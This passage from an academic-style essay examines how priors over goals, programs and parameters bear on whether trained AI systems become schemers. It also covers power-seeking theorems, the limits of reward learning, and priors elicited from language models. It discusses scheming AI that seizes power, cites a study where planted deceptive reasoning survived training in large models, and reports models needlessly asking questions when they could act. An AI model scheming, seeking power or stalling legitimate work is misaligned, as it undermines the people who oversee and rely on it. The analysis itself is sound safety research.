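Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objects in another comment that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Hubinger counts infinite random bit strings that a universal machine could read as programs. Listing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits, but a program for addition can be much shorter. The shorter program leaves more of the string free, so a larger share of strings contain it. Counting strings therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

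Hubinger argues that the same method can still favour scheming. Suppose a non-schemer has the simplest acceptable goal, which takes 12 bits to specify. Specifying that a goal is long-term takes 8 bits, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes 10 more, so any particular schemer takes 18 bits and is more complex than the non-schemer. But a schemer can have any long-term goal, so only the first 8 bits have to be right, and schemers as a group are 2⁴, or 16, times as probable as the non-schemer. If specifying that a goal is long-term took 15 bits instead of 8, the non-schemer would be 8 times as probable as the schemers.

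This calculation is the same as the one for eight versions of utilitarianism, except that the family is long-term goals. Splitting the family further doesn't raise its weight, but the weight depends heavily on the number of bits in the family's shared beginning, which nobody has measured.

One objection from Belrose and Pope's side was that Hubinger's prior isn't indifferent, because it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Hubinger replied that it comes from giving each bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1. Both descriptions are accurate, because the prior is uniform over strings but very uneven over programs, just as a uniform prior over the edge length of a cube is uneven over its volume. The more serious objection is that SGD adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths.

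Hubinger also cited an experiment in which researchers deliberately put deceptive reasoning into models. Further training removed it from small models but not from large ones. A critic answered that this doesn't show whether such reasoning would arise without anyone putting it there. Hubinger agreed that the results were evidence but not definitive.

### Goals, behaviours, programs and parameters

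A toy case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose one non-scheming goal and 1,024 scheming goals would all lead to perfect performance in training. After training, the non-schemer keeps working, while every schemer tries to seize power in the same way. Hubinger's bit counts are the same as in the example above. In the network, the non-schemer needs particular settings for 20 on/off parameters, and each schemer needs them for 35 because it has to do extra reasoning about when to act.

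| What gets equal weight | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Each goal | 99.9% |
| Each behaviour after training | 50% |
| Each endless string of program bits | 94% |
| Each setting of the parameters | 3% |

The numbers are invented, and other numbers could raise or lower the values in the last two rows. The last row assumes that the models don't overlap and that training is equally likely to reach any of the settings that work.

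Some of these units may be better than others. Belrose and Pope consider Huemer's suggestion that indifference should apply only to quantities that explain the others, which would favour counting goals if goals explain behaviour. They reject applying it to goals because they think a network learns many separate habits and a goal is only a convenient summary of them. Carlsmith answers that people's goals do seem to explain what they do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If a system plans in a similar way, its goals are more than a summary, but that wouldn't show that each goal is equally likely.

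Parameters have a better claim than goals or behaviours, because they are what SGD actually adjusts. But equal weight on parameter settings doesn't mean equal weight on the functions a network can compute, as a single artificial neuron shows. It has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (−1), and switches on if

b + w₁ × input 1 + w₂ × input 2

is positive. There are 16 possible rules for turning two on/off inputs into one on/off output. The table gives the probability of each rule if b, w₁ and w₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

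| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one input | 6 | 1/12 |
| Uses both inputs, like "and" or "or" | 8 | 1/16 |
| "Exactly one is on" or "both or neither" | 2 | 0 |

A uniform prior over rules would give each of them a probability of 1/16. Random parameters favour the simplest rules and give zero probability to two of the more complicated ones. How strongly they favour simple rules depends on how the designer codes the inputs. The neuron ignores both inputs with probability 1/6 when "off" is coded as −1 and 13/24 when it is coded as 0, although the parameters have the same distribution in both cases.

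Larger networks seem to behave in a similar way. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that random parameters produce simple functions more often than complex ones. A theoretical result known as the Levin bound predicts something like this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and c is a constant that depends on the network. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is not very informative, since it would apply to any distribution over parameters, and any function with a high probability has a short description in terms of that distribution. The experiments seem more informative because they use a practical measure of complexity, based on how well a function's outputs compress.

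They support Belrose and Pope's claim that a uniform distribution over functions is a bad model of a neural network. They don't settle whether networks favour schemers, partly because it's unclear how to convert simplicity into probability. Carlsmith estimates that pointing a system at the simplest non-scheming goal, instead of a simpler scheming one, might take at most 50 extra parameters if the system has 2⁵⁰ concepts and stores them efficiently. That is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a network with a trillion parameters. But if each extra parameter counts as one bit and halves a goal's probability, the scheming goal is about 10¹⁵ times more probable. Carlsmith considers its advantage very small. This is reasonable if simplicity matters because it frees up parameters for other uses, but not if SGD selects goals according to a 2^(−L) prior, where L is the goal's length in bits.

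### Theorems about seeking power

Other researchers count reward functions and work out what each would lead an agent to do. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient agent to keep its options open. They define "most" by counting the ways to rearrange the same rewards among the states. In the earlier example of four exits behind two doors, there are 24 ways to arrange four different rewards, and 18 of them put the highest reward behind the second door.

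So the theorem doesn't require a particular distribution of reward sizes, but "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight. Developers who train a robot to use the first exit aren't choosing a rearrangement at random. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and training may produce a system that doesn't maximize any simple reward function.

In related work, Gallow assumed that an agent's utilities for different outcomes are random and independent, with the same distribution for each outcome. Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's own desires and having more choices later, but not towards gathering resources or staying alive. Gallow concluded that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe.

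The bias against chance can be fairly small. Suppose an agent has three options. One leads to a single outcome with certainty, and each of the others is a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes. All five outcomes have independent Gaussian utilities with the same mean and spread. A gamble's expected utility is the average of two utilities, so it is less likely to be extreme. The certain option is therefore best with probability 0.37, compared with 0.33 if all three options were alike.

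Even this result depends on what counts as one outcome. If the certain outcome could happen in two equally likely ways, and each has an independent utility, the option becomes a fifty-fifty gamble like the others and its probability falls to 1/3. Giving the two ways unrelated utilities seems wrong if they differ only in the colour of a wall, but treating them as one outcome seems worse if they differ in whether a person survives.

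In a 2025 paper, Tarsney questioned whether options can always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. A workshop gives more power than a library to an agent that wants to build things, but less to one that wants to learn history, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals may be unable to rank the two. Tarsney concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but the claim may have little predictive value without information about those goals. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since an agent that could have both the workshop and the library would have little reason to settle for one.

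## When evidence outweighs the prior and when it cannot

Uniform priors over goals, behaviours or parameters can give very different starting probabilities, but an agent that keeps learning can move away from a bad prior. How quickly it does so depends on how much its hypotheses' predictions about what it will observe differ.

### The price of a split

Suppose the duty-based theory D and utilitarianism start at even odds. A designer then splits utilitarianism into m versions and gives every hypothesis the same probability, which raises the odds in favor of utilitarianism to m to 1. Each bit of evidence for D halves those odds, so log₂(m) bits bring them back to even. That is 3 bits for eight versions and about 10 for a thousand.

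That often takes little evidence. Suppose the agent asks a client about other moral cases to find out which theory she holds, and her answers fit her theory 80% of the time, as before. Each answer then shifts the odds by a factor of four, as each morning's drink did for the household robot, so if she holds D, the agent gains an average of 1.2 bits per question. Two or three questions are then enough to offset the rival theory's being split into eight versions, and eight or nine are enough for a thousand, as long as the questions differ enough for her answers to be independent.

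Getting back to even odds takes more evidence when versions come from combining details. Ten yes-or-no details about how to measure welfare produce 1,024 versions, and each further detail doubles that number and adds one bit to the evidence needed. A designer who lists 100 such details would need about 83 questions to get back to even odds.

Relabelling a continuous parameter also has a limited effect. The exchange rate k between quiet and company runs from 1/4 to 4, and a flat prior over k has k² times the density of a flat prior over 1/k. That ratio ranges from 1/16 to 16, so switching priors changes the odds between any two values of k by at most a factor of 256, or 8 bits. Once the evidence confines k to a narrow range, the ratio hardly varies within it, and two agents that started with different priors nearly agree.

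### What behaviour leaves open

Evidence can't shift the odds between hypotheses that give it the same probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions can't be distinguished using each of several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

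| What the agent observes | Reward functions it still can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any that make the same actions best |
| Choices whose probability rises exponentially with long-run value | Those that differ by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | At least those that are multiples of each other |
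| Comparisons with errors that are rarer when more is at stake | Only those that differ on moves that can't happen |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. When someone always picks the better of two options, we learn only which is better, but if they sometimes pick the worse one, we can also infer how much better the other is from how often they do so. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors.

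The remaining ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that fit the data also lead to the same decision in the planned use. This is usually true when an agent only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned.

### A repaired drinks machine

Suppose a drinks machine has one button, which produces tea or coffee with equal probability. Every morning a woman presses it instead of taking juice, which is worth 0.8 to her. Her robot sees only whether she presses the button. It has two hypotheses: tea is worth 2 to her and coffee 0, or coffee is worth 2 and tea 0. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average under both, so watching her for ten years would leave the odds between them unchanged.

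A technician then repairs the machine so that it makes only tea, and the robot has to bring her a drink. If the odds are even, tea is worth 1 on average and the robot brings tea. If the designers had split the coffee hypothesis in two, one for people who like the taste and one for people who want the caffeine, tea would be worth only 2/3 on average and the robot would bring juice. The same split had no effect before the repair.

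The hypotheses could be much further apart. Tea could be worth −100 and coffee 102, and she would still press the old button. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the results of an action change, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the changed action that average reward. Their proof uses reward functions that can value each result of each action separately. If the designers assume that tea is worth the same to her wherever it comes from, the robot could learn the answer by watching her order in a café, but that assumption is part of the prior.

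A small change to the machine would also have helped. If it made tea 70% of the time, pressing the button would be worth 1.4 to a tea lover and 0.6 to a coffee lover, who would take juice instead. Earlier researchers had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments. It cycles through the available ones until it has a rough estimate of the reward function, then selects those where the expert's behaviour would be most informative. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward, but it assumes that the designers know which features matter and how consistently the expert chooses.

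Some information never appears in demonstrations because the expert doesn't need to act on it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two doors, one hiding treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. An agent can listen for the tiger first, for a penalty of 1. The experts already know where the tiger is, so they never listen, and a robot can't learn the size of the penalty from them. Vuorio and colleagues supply a prior over it instead. If we ignore discounting, a robot that opens a door at random gets −45 on average, while one with perfect hearing that listens first gets 10 minus the penalty. It should therefore listen if it expects the penalty to be below 55. No demonstration could correct a prior over this penalty, but a wide range of priors would lead to the same choice.

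### Slightly wrong assumptions

So far the agent has had a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) examine what happens when the model is slightly wrong in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference.

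Suppose a person can walk from the hall to the garden directly or through the kitchen. Take any reward function, add 900 for entering the kitchen and subtract 1,000 for going from there to the garden. With a discount factor of 0.9 the changes cancel, so a robot that assumes 0.9 can't tell the new function from the old one. If the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the new function makes the kitchen route worse by 10, which may be enough to change which route she takes.

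A small error about the results of actions can do the same. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to end up to the right, up-right or down-right. One reward function could give 1 for each move, and another could give −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they look the same on the slippery grid, but on a grid with good grip, trying to move right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

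These are worst cases and may require strange rewards. If no adjustment in the garden example could exceed 10, the detour would change by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true one. A prior that makes huge, cancelling rewards improbable would have a similar effect, so it would protect against modelling errors as well as fill gaps in the data.

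### Evidence about moral theories

The client's answers are evidence about what she believes. To learn which moral theory is *true*, an agent needs observations that are more probable if one theory is true than if another is, and it is hard to say what those would be.

The most obvious source of evidence is people's judgments about particular cases. If these judgments are right 60% of the time, then each one that favors D in a case where D and utilitarianism disagree multiplies the odds on D by 1.5, which is about 0.58 bits. Six such judgments would more than offset the prior advantage utilitarianism gets from being counted as eight versions.

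But the 60% is based on the assumption that people's judgments depend on what is actually right. Perhaps people would disapprove of breaking promises whichever theory were true, because groups whose members keep promises do better. Their disapproval would then be equally probable under both theories, so it would not change the odds set by the designer's list. As Tarsney noted, we have no way to check how reliable such judgments are. Ten thousand people's judgments may also be little better evidence than one person's if they all had a similar upbringing.

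An agent can also learn from arguments. If someone shows that one of eight versions of utilitarianism contradicts itself, an agent that gave every hypothesis the same probability should lower the odds on the family from 8 to 1 to 7 to 1. This reverses part of the effect of the split without any observations. But most moral arguments show only that a theory implies something people find hard to accept, so the agent again has to decide how far to trust people's judgments. The comparison with scientific evidence therefore seems good for finding logical mistakes and learning what people believe, but much weaker for deciding which coherent theory is correct.

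### Acting on several priors

An agent that can't justify one list over another could have imprecise credences, made up of every prior that a reasonable list produces. In the promise example, the lists with one and two versions of utilitarianism give D credences of 1/2 and 1/3, so the agent could use the whole range from 1/3 to 1/2. If d is the credence in D, keeping the promise has a score of d and breaking it has a score of 0.8 × (1 − d).

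The agent then needs a rule for acting on a range of priors. It could act only when the same action is best under every prior in the range. It could pick the action whose lowest score across the range is highest. Or it could minimize its largest regret, where an action's regret under a prior is how far it scores below the best action under that prior.

When credence in duty ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, which act scores higher depends on the prior. Keeping the promise scores at least 0.33 and breaking it at least 0.40, so the worst-case rule selects breaking it. The regret rule also selects breaking it, because the largest regret is 0.10 for breaking the promise and 0.20 for keeping it. The next two rows of the table widen the range. The first adds a list with four versions of duty and three of utilitarianism, and the second adds a list with two versions of duty and one of utilitarianism.

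| Range of credences in D | Unanimity | Best worst case | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 1/2 | No verdict | Break | Break |
| 1/3 to 4/7 | No verdict | Break | Keep |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | No verdict | Keep | Keep |
| Everything between 0 and 1 | No verdict | Tie | Keep |

So the way hypotheses are divided still matters, because the designers have to decide which lists are reasonable enough to include. Halpern and Koller's results imply that only the range in the last row is unaffected by every change of vocabulary. With that range, the regret rule compares the largest possible loss from each action, which is 0.8 for keeping the promise and 1 for breaking it. Adding clones can't change those numbers, but adding a single version of utilitarianism on which everything matters three times as much raises the possible loss from keeping the promise to 2.4, and the rule switches to breaking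 it. The rule ignores how many hypotheses there are and gives great influence to whichever has the highest stakes.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend this kind of rule for reward functions. They minimize the largest loss over all reward functions that fit the data, and for planning, that loss is regret. With the repaired drinks machine, tea could be worse than juice by at most 0.8, and juice worse than tea by at most 1.2, so the robot brings tea however many versions of the coffee hypothesis there are. The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the task. If it is too large, they advise collecting more data or accepting weaker guarantees. In their paper on averaging rewards, they consider guarding against the worst case too conservative.

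### For and against imprecise credences

The main argument for imprecision is that an agent's credences should reflect only what the evidence supports. If nothing favours a credence of 1/2 over 1/3, an agent that picks one adds an assumption of its own. Imprecision also seems to fit how people respond to hard choices. An agent whose credence in D is exactly 4/9 is indifferent between keeping and breaking the promise, so even a tiny bonus for keeping it would decide the choice, whereas people who are torn between two options usually stay torn when someone offers them a dollar to pick one.

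Critics reply that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. Defenders can accept some arbitrariness and still say that a vague range adds less to the evidence than a precise credence.

Indecision is a more practical problem, since a robot has to act even when its priors disagree about what to do. The philosopher Adam Elga devised a case with two bets. One loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. If an agent's credence in the claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, its priors disagree about each bet, so the unanimity rule doesn't require it to accept either. It could turn down both, one after the other, and give up the guaranteed $5. The agent could avoid this by planning for both bets at once or by using a best guess to break ties, but a best guess makes it act on a single prior whenever its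 priors disagree.

Very wide ranges also prevent learning. If D's initial credence can be anything between 0 and 1, the range never narrows, because however much evidence favours D, some initial credences are so low that they remain close to 0 after updating. If the designers choose a minimum initial credence of 1%, four more duty-based answers than utilitarian ones are enough to raise even the lowest credence above 4/9, but this result depends on the minimum they choose.

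The range from 1/3 to 1/2 doesn't have this problem. One duty-based answer from the client moves it to 0.67 to 0.80, and one utilitarian answer moves it to 0.11 to 0.20. After either answer, every prior in the range leads to the same decision. With the drinks machine, even a modest range of credences would stay just as wide for ten years, which is at least a useful warning before anyone repairs it.

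### Priors learned from other people

Designers who want to know what a person values can base their prior on what other people value. Distinguishing eight kinds of utilitarian doesn't change the share of people who are utilitarians, so it doesn't change the prior probability that the person is one.

The partition can still affect estimates from small samples, because statisticians often add one imaginary person to each category so that none gets a probability of zero. Suppose half the people in a sample hold D and the other half hold some version of utilitarianism. With 10 people and eight versions, D gets a probability of 6/19, or 0.32, and an agent acting on the client's likely views breaks the promise. If the sample has 100 people instead, D gets 51/109, or 0.47, which is high enough for the agent to keep the promise.

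Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used a population to learn which preferences about an AI assistant's answers tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Their system asks each new user up to five questions, chosen for how much the answers would reveal about the user's other preferences. Its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and most of the advantage came from the learned correlations. The users were simulated, so real people may be less predictable.

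Learned correlations should also help with near-duplicates. If everyone who values courtesy also values tact, the answer to one question settles both, even if nobody has noticed that the two are nearly the same. But a population prior can mislead an agent about an unusual person. It also can't supply information that is missing from everyone's data, so watching a million people use the old drinks machine would reveal nothing about who likes tea.

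### Priors from language models

A language model can supply a prior without a survey. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) asked a language model which parts of a scene mattered for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". They then trained a reward model to give nearly the same reward when the other parts changed. This helped distinguish between reward functions that fit the same demonstrations, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that use language. They kept the parts judged irrelevant in the reward model's input, so the robot could recover if the language model had made a mistake.

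Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, set the prior for each feature separately. Suppose someone teaching a robot to carry coffee carefully avoids a laptop, pays little attention to how close the cup gets to people, and ignores an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and uses a flat prior for the distance to people. For the apple, it uses a prior concentrated near zero, because a language model judged apples irrelevant. The robot then asks mostly about people. In simulations with few questions, this approach beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. The choice of parametrization matters less here because the robot uses the flat prior mainly to decide what to ask about.

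Language models can also supply bad priors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used a reward function written by a language model as a starting point for training robots. The paper reports that this prior was the best of three on one benchmark, but that in a walking task it penalized moving faster than one metre per second and so rewarded staying still. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that, for ordinary statistical problems, language models' more confident priors were often worse than their vaguer ones.

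Asking a model several times doesn't help much. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models from Anthropic and Google to predict how strongly features affect an outcome, such as a house price. The errors were so strongly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) that averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. An agent that treated the 20 answers as independent would become confident in a shared mistake. On 18 other problems, the models' estimates helped on six and hurt on four.

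Much of the error arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own, not its effect with the other features held fixed. If something similar happens with values, near-duplicates are a particular danger. A model asked separately about courtesy and tact might give each the full weight of politeness, so that politeness counts twice. The models also relied on the features' names. When Zou and Liu hid the names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every feature the same standard prior centred on zero. Designers who get a prior over values from a model could ask for it with a short list of values and again with a longer one, then check whether the total weight on each family of related values stays the same.

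### Asking when the answer depends on the list

An agent with several priors can also ask the person, but it needs to ask only when the priors lead to different actions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this idea. A model should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. It should ask if each possible preference can be satisfied but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest change that makes it possible.

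GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93% of tasks, but 303 of its 321 failures came in cases where it already had enough information to act. Claude 5 Sonnet had a similar problem. A related test used pairs of similar tasks, and the model could act at once on only one task in each pair. When Li and colleagues spelled out what an answer had to contain, the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right rose from 77% to 98%.

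In the promise example, one question to the client raises the expected score by 0.16 if the credence in D is 1/3 and by 0.22 if it is 1/2. If asking itself lowers the score by less than 0.16, the agent should therefore ask under every prior in that range, even though whether it should keep the promise depends on the prior. The question is this useful because the agent wants to act on the client's own view. If it wants to know which theory is true, her answer is just one more moral judgment. At 60% reliability, an answer that supports duty would move the range only to between 0.43 and 0.60, and whether to keep the promise would still depend on the prior.
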